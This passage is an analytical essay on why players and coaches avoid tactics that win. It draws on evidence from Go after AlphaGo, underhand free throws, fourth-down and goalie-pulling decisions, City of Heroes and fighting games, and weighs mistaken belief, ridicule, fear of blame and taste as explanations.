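Both findings can be true. Beheim's main measure covers only the first two moves of a game, so it would miss even Ke Jie's record-breaking 3-3 invasion, which came on move 6. He also measured how common the openings were rather than how good they were. A measure of year-to-year change falls back once the change is over, even if players keep everything they learned. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that, ten years after AlphaGo's victory, professionals train with programs such as KataGo every day.

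His results suggest that human players were roughly right about how to start a game. Programs that learned without any human games arrived at much the same openings. The gains that Shin and colleagues found came mostly from moves after the opening.

In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (October 2026), which covers more of the game, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues measured how much of the board professionals leave unsettled at once. They treated each position as a network of stone groups and disputed areas. To find the links, they added a stone at a random empty point, recorded how KataGo's forecast of who would end up owning each area changed, and repeated this many times. Groups and areas got a strong link if they were close to each other and their forecasts moved together. The position's "strategic tension" is the largest eigenvalue of the table of links, which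 is high when one move can affect many parts of the board.

In professional tournament games, tension was fairly steady from 1980 to 2007. It began to rise after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has since stayed above its old level. Cerioli and colleagues conclude that professionals learned from programs not to simplify positions too early. Greater skill alone is unlikely to explain the rise, because among amateurs tension falls as players get stronger.

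The rise began eight years before AlphaGo's victory, though, when programs were still no match for top professionals, so something else may have started it. The older professionals also may not have been making a mistake. In close games, human players make more errors as unsettled fights pile up, while programs seem to keep their error rate low. A player who settles a group early might be misjudging the position, or might know from experience how hard an unsettled group is to keep track of.

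### What the speed of adoption shows

Suppose the club player from the invented board game believes that walling wins 45% of games, then sees convincing evidence that it wins 56%. Attacking wins 50%, so the player should start walling at the next meeting. A player who already knew the true figure, but avoided walling because being mocked would be as bad as losing 8 points, learns nothing from the evidence and keeps attacking. When players take up a tactic soon after somebody reveals how well it works, that is strong evidence that they hadn't known.

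Quick adoption doesn't prove that players had no other objection. A player who switches may still mind the mockery, but less than they value the 6 points that walling gains. The revelation can also weaken the objection, as when a world champion makes a move respectable by using it. And players sometimes follow fashion, so quick adoption is better evidence of what they believed than of whether the tactic is good. For the 3-3 invasion, there is a strong case that players avoided it out of ignorance, because they had already given their reason, that it loses too much influence, and they changed their minds when they saw a version that lost less.

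Slow adoption is much harder to interpret. The Korean professionals went 19 months with little improvement, and nothing suggests that they disapproved of AlphaGo's style or found it ugly. They had seen the moves but didn't yet understand why they worked. From move 51 to move 140, they showed no clear improvement even after they had access to Leela Zero's reasoning, perhaps because middle-game positions are too complicated and varied for its lessons to carry over. An observer who knew only that professionals had seen a stronger way to play and hadn't adopted it might have blamed pride, taste or pressure from other players.

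## Ridicule, ostracism and retaliation

Some players avoid a tactic they know wins because other people will punish them for using it. This is social sanction, the S in the model, and it applies even when they win. A kicker who dreads having a penalty down the middle saved and a coach who expects blame if an unusual plan loses have a different worry, because they fear only what happens if the tactic fails.

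Some sanctions enforce fair play, while others enforce fashion or an image, such as manliness. Members of the invented club might mock walling because it harms the opponent, who has nothing to do for four hours, or only because it makes the player look timid. Knowing who is complaining can help distinguish the two kinds of sanction. Opponents have the most reason to object to an unfair tactic, whereas even teammates, who benefit from the wins, may laugh at one that looks silly.

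### The underhand free throw

In basketball, a foul often gives the other team free throws, which are unguarded shots taken from 15 feet and worth one point each. Nearly everyone shoots them overhand, releasing the ball near the forehead. An underhand shooter holds the ball low in both hands and swings it up toward the basket.

Rick Barry shot this way throughout his professional career. When he retired in 1980, he had made 90.0% of his free throws, the highest percentage in National Basketball Association (NBA) history, according to Arkansas Online. In Gladwell's *The Big Man Can't Shoot* (2016), a podcast episode about why good ideas fail to spread, Barry explains that the arms hang naturally and the ball lands softly, so a slightly inaccurate shot may still bounce in.

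Barry resisted when his father suggested the underhand free throw in high school, saying that girls shot that way and people would make fun of him. His father answered that they couldn't make fun of him if the shots went in. Barry recalls that at an early away game a spectator called him a sissy, and the man next to him asked why he was mocking someone who didn't miss.

This ridicule was about appearance. An underhand shot takes nothing from the other team that an equally accurate overhand shot wouldn't.

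The best-known player to give in to such ridicule is Wilt Chamberlain, who was one of the most dominant basketball players ever but among the worst at free throws. In Gladwell's account, Chamberlain was making 40% of them until he switched to shooting underhand in the 1961–62 season. He then made more than 60%, including 28 of 32 on the night he scored a record 100 points, but he went back to shooting overhand. He wrote in his autobiography that he "felt silly, like a sissy" shooting underhand, and that he knew he was wrong.

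According to The Olympians' *Wilt Chamberlain's 100-Point Game Part 2*, Chamberlain changed back the following year. The next table compares that popular account with his regular-season record from Basketball Reference.

| Season | Made / attempted | Percentage | Style in the popular account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–60 | 577 / 991 | 58.2% | Overhand |
| 1960–61 | 531 / 1,054 | 50.4% | Overhand |
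| 1961–62 | 835 / 1,363 | 61.3% | Underhand |
| 1962–63 | 660 / 1,113 | 59.3% | Overhand |
| 1963–64 | 540 / 1,016 | 53.1% | Overhand |
| 1964–65 | 408 / 880 | 46.4% | Overhand |
| 1965–66 | 501 / 976 | 51.3% | Overhand |
| 1966–67 | 386 / 875 | 44.1% | Overhand |
| 1967–68 | 354 / 932 | 38.0% | Overhand |

Chamberlain was never a 40% free-throw shooter before 1961–62. His free-throw percentage rose by 10.9 percentage points that season, worth almost two extra points a game at 17 attempts. But it had fallen by 7.8 percentage points the year before, with no reported change of style, and it fell by 11.6 between 1970–71 and 1971–72. It fell by only two percentage points in the season after he supposedly gave up the underhand shot.

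The last row is a bigger problem because Isaacs, in *Wilt's Incredible Foul Hang Up*, describes Chamberlain shooting underhand at the 1968 All-Star Game, during his worst season. He made one of four. Either he didn't give up the shot when the popular account claims, or he went back to it. Nobody seems to have recorded how many of his shots in any season were underhand.

The 100-point game adds little to the evidence for underhand free throws. A player who makes 61.3% of his free throws, as Chamberlain did that season, would make at least 28 of 32 about once in 900 tries. People remember the game because it was exceptional, even by his own underhand standard. In his other games that season, he made 60.6%.

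Chamberlain gave another explanation for his troubles in his 1973 autobiography, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *In Search of a Better Free Throw*: "the more different ways I tried to shoot, the worse I got." He may have both felt like a sissy and never stuck with any method for long. Shooting overhand wouldn't have spared him much ridicule unless the ball went in, since crowds already mocked him. When he finally made one at the All-Star Game, Isaacs writes, the cheers were "mocking and derisive."

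Shaquille O'Neal, another great center, made 52.7% of his free throws and told Barry that he would rather make none than shoot underhand. In Business Insider's *Shaq reveals why he never tried the underhand free throw technique*, he says that the shot is boring and that he is "too cool for that." He also says it isn't proven, since a couple of players' success doesn't mean that anybody can do it. In the model, boredom counts as effort, the lack of proof means a low q, and being "too cool" is either sanction or distaste, so O'Neal might refuse even if nobody laughed.

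Better evidence of social sanction comes from an NBA player whom Barry coached but won't name. Barry says the player learned to shoot underhand very well in practice but never had the nerve to do it when he went back to his team. Unlike O'Neal, this player had practiced the shot and seen it work, but his audience changed when he rejoined his team. This is still a single anecdote from the shot's most committed advocate.

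### Is the underhand shot better?

Players who refuse the underhand shot are avoiding a winning tactic only if the shot helps. In *Optimal strategies for throwing accurately*, Venkadesan and Mahadevan (2017) mathematically modeled the arm as a rigid bar that swings from the shoulder and releases a ball at some angle and speed. Many combinations of angle and speed send the ball to the center of a target, and they asked which of these best tolerates small mistakes.

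For small errors at release, the ball misses by at most λ times the size of the error. If λ is 2, an error of 0.01 in the model's units makes the ball miss by up to 0.02 arm lengths. Accuracy is 1/λ, so the most accurate throw has the smallest λ.

For a target 1.5 arm lengths below the shoulder, such as a wastepaper basket, overarm throws were more accurate. For a target 1.5 arm lengths above it, the best underarm throw was more accurate, but it quickly lost that advantage if the thrower aimed for a slightly wrong angle. Venkadesan and Mahadevan call aiming for the wrong angle a planning error, as opposed to a slip in carrying out a good plan. Without planning errors, the model strongly favored underarm throws at targets above the shoulder and just beyond arm's reach, but with large planning errors it favored overarm throws almost everywhere.

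A basketball hoop is above the shoulder, but a free throw travels far beyond arm's reach. Harvard SEAS's *science behind making perfect pitch*, a university news item about the study, suggests that the "granny throw" may be more accurate than the overhand free throw, but also reports that overhand throws are more forgiving over long distances. The study's model leaves out spin and the rim, so it can't test Barry's claim about soft bounces either.

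Whether underhand free throws work better than overhand ones may depend on practice. An expert who knows the right angle could do better underhand while a beginner does worse, so a player who tries the shot for a week could wrongly conclude that it doesn't work. Barry's record shows that one very good shooter could reach 90% underhand, but not what he would have made overhand after the same years of practice. A proper test would randomly assign poor shooters to practice one style or the other for a season, then compare their results in games.

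For now, the underhand shot is a plausible winning tactic for some players, which is enough to make its rarity odd. In 2016, Gladwell found only two players among thousands in college basketball who shot underhand, one of them Barry's son. Arkansas Online found none in the NBA in 2021.

### Waiting for others to go first

A player who would shoot underhand if ten others did may never do it alone. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, describes such choices using a person's threshold, which is the number or share of other people who must do something before that person joins in. At that point, the benefits of joining in start to outweigh the drawbacks for that person.

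Suppose the invented club has ten members, and each gains 6 points by walling but loses 8 to mockery if no one else walls. Each other member who walls reduces that loss by 1 point. With two others walling, the loss is still 6 and cancels the gain, but with three it is 5, so the threshold is 3. A thick-skinned member who never loses more than 5 points to mockery has a threshold of 0 and will start alone.

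The table shows three clubs whose members differ in how much they mind.

| Club | Members' thresholds | Average threshold | Members who end up walling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
| B | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 1 |
| C | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 0 |

In club A, the member with threshold 0 starts walling, which brings in the member with threshold 1, and so on until everyone walls. Club B differs from club A by one point in one member's threshold, and as a result nobody is willing to be second. Club C's members are on average more willing to wall than those of the other two clubs, but each would do so only if three others did, so nobody does. If three of them agreed to wall for a month, the other seven would join and none of the ten would have a reason to stop.

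To find the outcome for any group, let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or less. If a share r(t) is using the tactic now, the share next time is r(t + 1) = F(r(t)). The process stops where F(r) = r. In Granovetter's own example of 100 potential rioters, changing one person's threshold from 1 to 2 reduces the riot from 100 people to one. He concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes." An observer who visited clubs A and C, for instance, would probably guess that C's members disapproved more.

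Real groups may be less fragile than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individuals' behavior makes the outcome less sensitive to such small differences. In club B, for example, a second member who walled one evening on a whim could lead the rest to wall too.

Gladwell applies the idea to basketball, saying that Barry had a low threshold and Chamberlain a high one. He treats thresholds as peer pressure, separate from what people believe. Granovetter's definition is broader, because the benefits and drawbacks a person weighs depend partly on whether the tactic seems to work. When O'Neal remarked that only a couple of players had succeeded, he could have been waiting for more evidence. Good data from a trial would persuade a player like that, but a player who fears mockery needs other players to use the tactic too.

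### Twixt in City of Heroes

David Myers, a media professor at Loyola University in New Orleans, faced much harsher sanctions. He played City of Heroes, an online game about superheroes and villains, as a hero named Twixt. In 2006 the designers added a zone called Recluse's Victory, where the two sides fight over seven small forts and a side wins by capturing six. According to The Alexandrian, Myers used whatever tactics the rules allowed to win there.

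The most hated of these was "droning." Robots guarded each side's base and instantly destroyed any enemy who came close, sending the character back across the map. Twixt had a power that could pull distant opponents to his side, so he would stand beside a friendly robot and pull a villain into its range. The game gave no reward for this and didn't penalize the victim, but droning took a villain out of the fight for a while, which was useful when the heroes were outnumbered.

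Players had debated droning at length on the game's forums, and it was against custom. They asked Twixt to stop, then complained to the moderators, who did nothing. Players then insulted him, threatened him with violence outside the game, and flooded him with private messages. About three months in, he droned a respected member of his own group of longtime companions, who was playing as a villain, and the group expelled him. Players also questioned anyone who fought beside him. For long stretches, the shared aim in the zone was to kill Twixt.

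Myers reports much the same reaction on all three of the game's servers he tried. He also reports that he won the zone hundreds of times in about a year, while his opponents won it fewer than 20 times, and that other players who relied on teleporting either changed how they played or left.

Unlike ridicule, retaliation can make a winning tactic lose, for example when everyone in the zone hunts the player who uses it. By Myers's count, droning never stopped winning for him, but a weaker player might have lost more fights than they won with it.

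Nearly all of this comes from Myers, who ran the experiment, was the victim and chose which messages to quote. The New Atlantis retells the story but cautions that it is Myers's version. Broken Toys' *Transgressive Behavior* quotes records of Twixt's kills and some of his chat, including "vengence weenie alert!" and a repeated "hoho," so players may have hated him partly for his manner.

Other players describe the dispute differently. One wrote in the forum discussion *'Twixt'?* that droning was technically within the rules but cowardly, because it involved no fight and no skill. Another, who wasn't trying to capture forts at all, recalls in *Regarding Twixt* that the zone was one of the fastest places to raise a villain from level 40 to level 50. For such players the value of winning, V, was close to zero, so they had no reason to drone anyone even without a rule against it. To them, Twixt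 was a nuisance who interrupted what they were doing.

Myers answered some of the criticism in another forum discussion, *Myers (Twixt) Behavioral CoX Study*. He wrote that droning was not typical of Twixt's play, and that critics had distorted his play to make it seem unskilled and unethical. If he is right, the reaction doesn't show how much players minded droning in particular.

One participant's report can establish that a tactic the rules allow may bring expulsion and threats, but not how often that happens or which part of Twixt's conduct caused it. Playing on three servers helps a little, but the same man played the same way on each, and his reputation grew as he moved. To separate the causes, someone would need to play a polite character who uses the tactic and a rude one who doesn't.

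### Whether these sanctions enforce norms

The rule against droning fits Bicchieri's account of a social norm well. Players knew the rule, expected one another to follow it, and thought others were entitled to expect the same of them. Their interests conflicted because each side could gain by droning, but everyone might have had a worse time if both sides did. Complaints about some legal dismissals in cricket have a similar basis.

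The underhand free throw fits Bicchieri's definition less well. Players expect others to shoot overhand, and expect laughter if they don't, but people can laugh at an odd-looking shot without believing that anyone ought to avoid it. Barry's first reaction suggests a norm about how men should behave. But in Gladwell's episode a player on the Columbia University women's team also called it a "granny shot", and none of her teammates wanted to switch, so manliness can't be the whole explanation. The definition also requires that players as a group gain something when everyone shoots overhand, and they don't. On Bicchieri's account, the overhand shot looks more like a fashion backed by ridicule.

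Whether such a rule should be kept depends on whom it protects and what harm it does. Mocking the underhand shot protects nobody, may deprive a poor shooter's team of a point or two a game, and can discourage players from practicing long enough to learn whether the shot suits them.

The rule against droning is easier to defend, because it protects players from being removed from a fight without a chance to respond. A player who might either use the tactic or have it used on them could reasonably agree to give it up. But the rule also favored characters without the teleporting power, and it protected people who wanted to collect levels in a zone built for combat. Myers argues that such social pressure stops players from finding out what a game allows, and Wirman, in *Play Redux is Solo-Play*, says Myers's book expresses a worry that norms threaten the "selfish" essence of play. Myers has a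 point about variety, since players who gave up teleporting also gave up tactics that nobody had complained about.

His appeal to the written rules is weaker. Another player in *'Twixt'?* objected that it puts what a player can do above everything else, as if never being banned proved that Twixt had done nothing wrong. Moderators may tolerate a tactic without endorsing it. Even if the players were right about droning, that wouldn't justify threatening to kill someone over it. They could have asked the designers to make the robots ignore anyone who had just been teleported, which would have protected every villain in the zone without anyone punishing Twixt.

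## Blame for losing in an unusual way

Some social sanctions apply only when a tactic fails. A coach or player who fails with an unusual tactic takes more blame than one who fails in the usual way. In the model, S is then the extra blame multiplied by the chance of failing, rather than a fixed amount. By contrast, spectators may laugh at an underhand free throw even when the ball goes in.

*Pulling the Goalie* (Asness and Brown, 2018) quotes the economist John Maynard Keynes's remark that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally." Even if Keynes underestimated how much unconventional success helps a reputation, a coach can still have reason to avoid a winning tactic.

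### A coach who wants to keep the job

Suppose a coach has one important game left. The usual plan wins 50% of such games and an unusual plan wins 54%. The team's owner always keeps a coach who wins. After a loss, the owner keeps the coach 70% of the time if the plan was the usual one, but only 55% of the time if it was unusual. The coach's chances of keeping the job are:

Usual plan: 0.50 × 100% + 0.50 × 70% = 85%

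Unusual plan: 0.54 × 100% + 0.46 × 55% = 79%

A coach who mainly wants to stay employed picks the usual plan, knowing that it wins less often.

Even a little extra blame for an unusual loss would make the usual plan safer for the coach. The unusual plan prevents four losses in every 100 games, and each loss lowers the coach's chance of keeping the job by 30 percentage points, so the average benefit is 1.2 points per game. But the coach risks extra blame in the 46 games that the unusual plan still loses. That blame outweighs the benefit if it lowers the chance of keeping the job by more than about 2.6 points per loss (1.2 ÷ 0.46).

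The next table adds two coaches in other positions.

| Coach | Keeps job after a usual loss | Keeps job after an unusual loss | Keeps job overall, usual plan | Keeps job overall, unusual plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 55% | 85% | 79% |
| Completely secure | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Must win | 0% | 0% | 50% | 54% |

The secure coach can simply choose the plan that wins more often. So can the coach who must win, since no loss is forgivable.

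### Fourth down in American football

In American football, a team has four plays, called downs, to move the ball 10 yards, and gets four more if it succeeds. On fourth down, the coach can punt (kick the ball far downfield to the opponents), try a field goal (a kick worth three points), or "go for it" with an ordinary play. If that play doesn't gain the remaining yards, the opponents take over where it ended.

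In *Do Firms Maximize?*, Romer (2005) used data from 732 National Football League (NFL) games between 1998 and 2000 to estimate the value of each choice. He included only first quarters, when scoring more points on average also improves a team's chance of winning.

He first estimated what it is worth to start a new set of downs at each point on the field. The value is the average number of points by which the team will outscore its opponents from then on:

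Value now = average of (net points before the next situation + value of the next situation)

The next situation is a new set of downs or a kickoff, and its value counts as negative if the opponents have the ball. Romer used 11,112 situations to solve for all the values together. Having the ball was worth −1.6 points one yard from a team's own goal line and about 5.6 points one yard from the opponents' goal line.

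He then valued kicks using the results of 2,560 actual kicks. Teams went for it on fourth down too rarely for him to value those attempts the same way, so he used 4,733 third-down plays instead. To check this, he looked at 1,338 fourth-down attempts from all four quarters, excluding the last two minutes of each half. Their results were almost exactly what the third-down plays predicted.

His clearest example is a fourth down two yards from the opponents' goal line. A field goal attempt is almost certain to score three points, and trying for a touchdown scores seven about three times in seven, so both choices average about three points. But a failed touchdown attempt usually leaves the opponents with the ball two yards from their own goal line, while after any score they receive a kickoff and start from a much better position. Trying for the touchdown is therefore better if it works more than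 about 18% of the time, and it raises the chance of winning by about three percentage points. Teams were in this position nine times and kicked every time.

Coaches kicked on 959 (90%) of the 1,068 fourth downs where going for it was better. They went for it on only nine of the 1,604 where kicking was better.

Romer considered whether failure might demoralize a team, but found that after 636 very bad plays, such as losing the ball, teams did no worse than their field position predicted. He estimated that better fourth-down choices throughout games would win a team slightly more than one extra game every three seasons. *What was lost?*, which compared similar plays over 13 seasons, estimates that a more aggressive strategy would add about 0.4 wins a year.

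### How certain the estimates are

Newer models estimate the chance of winning directly, accounting for the score and the clock. Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2023) argue in *Analytics, have some humility* that analysts trust these models too much. Their data covered 229,635 first-down plays but only 4,101 games. Every play in a game shares the same final result, so the data contain much less information than that many independent plays would.

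Brill and colleagues measured the uncertainty by drawing games at random from the record, allowing repeats, and refitting their model to 101 of these samples. They then counted how many of the refitted models gave the same best choice. In one 2023 game, the New England Patriots were four points behind and 17 yards from the goal line, and they needed three yards for a first down. A popular model estimated that going for it would gain 3.6 percentage points and rated the choice "strong." Brill and colleagues estimated a gain of 1.1 points, with a 90% interval from −4 to 5, and a field goal was the better choice in 44% of their refitted models.

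The best choice was clear on only 48% of fourth downs from 2018 to 2022, meaning that at least 83% of the refitted models gave the same best choice. Another 27% were uncertain, with less than 67% agreement. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because this method can't detect mistakes in the model's design. The public data also round distances to whole yards, although a few inches can change the decision.

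This is a good reason not to criticize a coach over a close call, but it doesn't excuse coaches in general. On the calls that Brill and colleagues were confident about, coaches chose correctly 91% of the time when they should have kicked, but only 49% when they should have gone for it.

Coaches now go for it on fourth down much more often. PFF's *Identifying the NFL's most and least aggressive teams on fourth down* reports a record average of 30.75 attempts per team in the 2025 season, up from 16.72 ten years earlier. Adjusted for the season's growth from 16 to 17 games, the rate rose from about 1.05 to 1.81 attempts per team per game. Romer's counts for 1998 to 2000 also give a rate of about 1.05, which suggests that coaches changed very little between then and 2015.

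Punts fell from 4.2 per team per game in 2023 to 3.5 in 2025, according to NBC Sports' *Punts are at an all-time low*, although new kickoff rules and better kickers contributed.

### Removing the goalkeeper in ice hockey

A losing ice hockey team can replace its goalie with a sixth attacker. Asness and Brown calculated when to do this, using scoring rates from the 2015–16 season of the National Hockey League (NHL). The table shows the chance of a goal in any ten seconds.

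| | Losing team scores | Leading team scores |
|---|---|---|
| Goalie stays | 0.65% | 0.65% |
| Goalie removed | 1.97% | 4.30% |

Removing the goalie worsens a team's average goal difference, but a team that is already behind loses little by conceding again and gains a lot by scoring. At the scoring rates used here, a team one goal behind with five minutes left has about a 27% chance of scoring the next goal before time runs out if it removes the goalie at once, and about 21% if it waits until the last minute.

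Asness and Brown's full calculation also allows for later goals. They worked backward from the final ten seconds. At each step, they compared the average league points from removing the goalie and from waiting, assuming the best choices afterward. A team one goal behind should remove its goalie with 6:10 left, and a team two goals behind should remove its goalie with 13:00 left. Over a season, this is worth about four more league points than never removing the goalie, or two wins.

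The best time to pull the goalie depends on the scoring rates. If the losing team's chance of scoring without its goalie were 25% lower than in the table (1.48% instead of 1.97%), the best time when one goal behind would be about four minutes from the end. Waiting until the last minute would be right only if that chance were at least 60% lower, or about 0.79%. *A Modification to Pull the Goalie that Takes the State of Play* adds the position of the puck to the model. Zaman had calculated in 2001 that a team one goal behind should pull its goalie with 8:07 left if the puck is near the opponents' goal, but with 5:09 left if the puck is near its own goal.

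Coaches were slow to act on such advice. The tactic dates from a 1931 playoff game, when Art Ross of the Boston Bruins pulled his goalie with a minute left. In 1986 Morrison and Wheat recommended pulling the goalie with two to two and a half minutes left. According to Asness and Brown, coaches had only recently begun to do so earlier by 2018, and they still usually waited until a minute to a minute and a half remained.

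Asness and Brown think blame is part of the reason. A coach who is two goals behind, removes the goalie with ten minutes left and loses 5–0 will face harsh criticism. One who waits until the final minute and loses 2–1 can say that the team played hard and was unlucky.

### Why coaches changed slowly

Coaches may have believed that the usual choice won more often, as Go professionals did when they rejected the early 3-3 invasion. They may have known that it won less often but feared blame if they lost with an unusual one. Or they may have known about the analysis but not trusted it enough to give up a familiar method. These explanations lead to different predictions.

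| Explanation | Coaches with secure jobs | After the analysis became public |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken belief | Act like other coaches who believe the same | Change as they learn of the analysis and accept it |
| Fear of blame | Use the unusual tactic more | Change little until critics accept the tactic, then change quickly |
| Caution under uncertainty | Act like other coaches with the same doubts | Change first where the evidence is clear, and stay divided on close calls |

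Coaches could plausibly be mistaken about which tactics win, because they would struggle to notice the error. One extra win every three seasons is hard to distinguish from ordinary luck, while everyone remembers a failed fourth down. In hockey, the Soviet coach Viktor Tikhonov kept his goalie on the ice while losing 4–3 to the United States at the 1980 Olympics. One of his players later explained that the team had never practiced with six attackers, because Tikhonov "just didn't believe in it."

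The best evidence for fear of blame comes from college football. *Decision-making on the hot seat and the short list* (2018) predicted each coach's chances of being fired or promoted from information available before the season. Coaches more likely to be fired went for it less often on fourth down, and those more likely to be promoted went for it more often. A mistaken belief about football wouldn't by itself produce this pattern. But coaches in danger of being fired often have weaker teams, so the result depends on how well the study adjusted for team quality.

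The evidence from professional football is less clear. PFF's list of the teams with the fewest attempts from 2021 to 2025 includes the Kansas City Chiefs, the San Francisco 49ers and the Pittsburgh Steelers, whose well-respected coaches presumably had little to fear from one failed play. But the number of attempts is a poor measure of caution, because a team that is usually ahead has less need to take risks. The Seattle Seahawks made the fewest attempts, and their choices were in line with PFF's model.

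The timing doesn't settle the question either. Romer's paper was online by about 2002, and an ESPN columnist complained in 2006 that professional football was ignoring it. Fear of blame would produce a long delay followed by a rapid rise, but that pattern could also mean that coaches took years to be persuaded or that teams gradually hired people who understood the analysis. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Decision making under cognitive pressure* (2021) reports that Bill Belichick, who won six championships with the Patriots, had read Romer's paper and used it, but he also had an unusually secure job.

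Romer had proposed his own test of whether coaches were cautious because of fixed preferences, such as a dislike of seeing their chance of winning drop during a game, or because they were making mistakes. Better data would gradually correct mistakes but wouldn't change behavior based on fixed preferences. The rise in attempts counts against fixed preferences as the whole explanation. It doesn't rule out fear of blame, though, because publishing the analysis also changes what critics think of a coach who follows it.

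Caution under uncertainty explains some close calls, but an uncertain estimate can be wrong in either direction, so uncertainty alone is no reason to kick. A coach also needs a reason to trust the usual choice more, such as a belief that experienced coaches know things the model leaves out. Brian Kelly, then coach of Louisiana State University, seems to have held a view like this. In CBS Sports' *No punt intended*, he says his team once punted against its book's recommendation to go for it, and that a coach still has to be "intuitive." He also called another decision wrong after an attempt failed, although a failed play doesn't show that trying it was a mistake.

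All three explanations probably played a part. The college study makes blame hard to dismiss, but nobody has shown how much of the delay it caused. Blame also doesn't explain why the habit was to kick too often instead of too rarely, because, as Romer points out, punishing coaches for being different would keep any established habit in place.

### The coach's interest and the team's

Coaches still take criticism for failed attempts. In October 2026, Dan Campbell of the Detroit Lions went for it on fourth down deep in his own half, with the score tied and less than five minutes left. The play failed. Sports Illustrated's *Dan Campbell's Puzzling Fourth-Down Calls Nearly Cost Lions in Win Over Packers* criticized him, although one model had rated the decision a toss-up and the Lions won.

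A commentator who insists that a coach "has to kick there" is usually giving advice about how to win, though it can sound like a norm, as it can when a Go teacher says "we don't play there." Opponents don't think a team has wronged them by going for it, and the team's own fans are delighted when it works. Critics blame the coach for what they take to be bad judgment, and would have no reason to if they came to see the decision as a good one. This blame isn't enough for a social norm under Bicchieri's definition, which requires people to think that others are entitled to expect them to conform.

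The coach, who chooses the tactic, has a conflict of interest with the team, which wants to win. Economists call this an agency problem. It arises here because the owner can see the result more easily than judge the decision. In the invented example, the owner could fix it by promising to treat both kinds of loss alike. The coach would then keep the job 86% of the time with the unusual plan and 85% with the usual one, and so would have a reason to choose the plan that wins more often.

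## Dislike of ugly or cheap play

Some players turn down a winning tactic because they dislike it, even without pressure from an owner or a crowd. In the model, this is distaste, D. The dislike counts as taste if the player would still decline the tactic in private and without punishment, and doesn't think other players have to decline it too.

Commoncog's *Are You Playing to Play, or Playing to Win?* gives a first-hand example from judo. The writer took up the sport at 15 and admired only the upright, dynamic style of Japanese competitors, who start at about six. That style required more technique than a late starter could acquire, and the writer never did well at national championships.

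The writer also refused to grab an opponent's high collar, a grip that gives control of the head. At first this was because the writer was short at 15 and others had warned that the grip wouldn't work. Over time, avoiding it became a point of pride, and a win without it felt worth more. The reason had changed from a low q to a high D, but an observer couldn't have noticed because the behavior stayed the same.

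The father of the American Olympic medalist Jimmy Pedro started even later, at 19, but made the opposite choice and concentrated on grip fighting, which can stop a more skilled opponent from throwing at all. The Pedros turned it into a teachable system, although it often led to dull matches won on small points or penalties. Jimmy Pedro later coached the first American to win Olympic gold in judo. He also credits conditioning, groundwork and toughness, so his record doesn't show how many matches the writer lost because of taste.

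A player's taste can be hard to distinguish from a desire to be admired. Shohei Ono won his second Olympic judo gold during a seven-year unbeaten streak without ever aiming to win on penalties alone, and judo fans love him for it. He may dislike winning on penalties, enjoy being loved, or be good enough not to need penalties to win. Commoncog also mentions Roger Federer's one-handed backhand, which is harder to play than the two-handed kind. But Federer says he can't hit a two-handed backhand and wants his children to learn it, so his choice sounds more like a limit of ability than a matter of taste.

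### When a taste becomes a demand

Avoiding a tactic is enough for players who only dislike using it, but not for those who dislike games in which it appears, because their opponents can still use it.

Suppose two members of the invented club dislike any game with a wall in it as much as losing 4 points, no matter who builds the wall. As before, a win is worth 100 points and walling wins 56% of games against an attacker. If both wall, each wins half the games. The table shows one member's score.

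| | Opponent attacks | Opponent walls |
|---|---|---|
| Member attacks | 50 | 44 − 4 = 40 |
| Member walls | 56 − 4 = 52 | 50 − 4 = 46 |

A player scores more by walling, whatever the opponent does, so both members wall and score 46 points each. If neither walled, they would each score 50 and have a game they preferred. Neither can reach that outcome alone, so each has a reason to want a rule that binds the other. Once the members expect one another not to wall, and think they are entitled to expect it, their shared taste has become a social norm in Bicchieri's sense.

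People may keep describing the norm in terms of taste. Wilson (2012), in *#Redux*, discusses a famous case from *The Master of Go*, Yasunari Kawabata's partly fictional account of a 1938 match between the Go master Shusai and a younger challenger, Kitani Minoru. The match lasted months, and each player had 40 hours of thinking time. At the end of each session, the player whose turn it was sealed a move in an envelope so that neither could spend the break working out a reply.

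Kitani, who was short of time, once sealed a move far from the main fight that Shusai would have to answer. This gave Kitani several days, off the clock, to think about the fight. Shusai was so angry that he nearly forfeited. In Kawabata's telling, Shusai compared the move to smearing ink over a picture the two had painted together.

Shusai's complaint was about beauty, but he also thought Kitani had wronged him, so his objection wasn't only a matter of taste. Kawabata, who took Shusai's side, wrote that insensitivity to an opponent's feelings can ruin a masterpiece. Others at the time thought the position called for such a move. Some have argued that Shusai was notorious for similar tricks, which would mean he didn't share the taste he demanded of Kitani.

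Players of fighting games, video games in which two characters try to knock each other out, have enforced such demands with violence. *Counterproductive Winning* (2009) recalls that people were beaten up outside arcades for using throws in Street Fighter II. Blocking stops most attacks in that game, but a throw grabs and damages an opponent who is blocking. In response, the players who ran the fighting-game website SRK began to promote a philosophy of "playing to win."

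### Sirlin's argument

David Sirlin, a game designer who competed in Street Fighter tournaments, became the best-known advocate of this philosophy. In *Introducing...the Scrub*, a chapter of his book, he argues roughly as follows:

1. Playing to win means doing whatever most increases the chance of winning.
2. A game recognizes only winning and losing, and has no concept of honor or cheapness.
3. Players who refuse a legal tactic because it is "cheap" are therefore following rules that they invented.
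4. Most tactics that seem unbeatable have counters, but players discover these only by using the tactics and facing them.
5. Players who refuse the tactics never reach that level. They are playing a homemade version of the game, and they aren't playing to win.

Sirlin calls such players "scrubs." He says a scrub complains about repeated throws, opponents who keep their distance and fire projectiles, and anyone who protects a lead until time runs out. He argues that if an opponent can counter a repeated move, they should, and if they can't, the player would be a fool to stop using it.

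Sirlin once threw an opponent five times in a row. The opponent knew the game well and kept performing "dragon punches," which require a precise joystick movement within a fraction of a second. The opponent called the throws cheap and asked whether throwing was all Sirlin could do. Sirlin told him to play to win, "not to do 'difficult moves.'"

It's unclear whether this opponent had a taste in the sense used here. He may have disliked throws, or he may have resented losing to them because he didn't know how to counter them. A better test would be whether he also refused to throw when a throw would have won him the match. Sirlin suspects that some players define skill as whatever they are good at.

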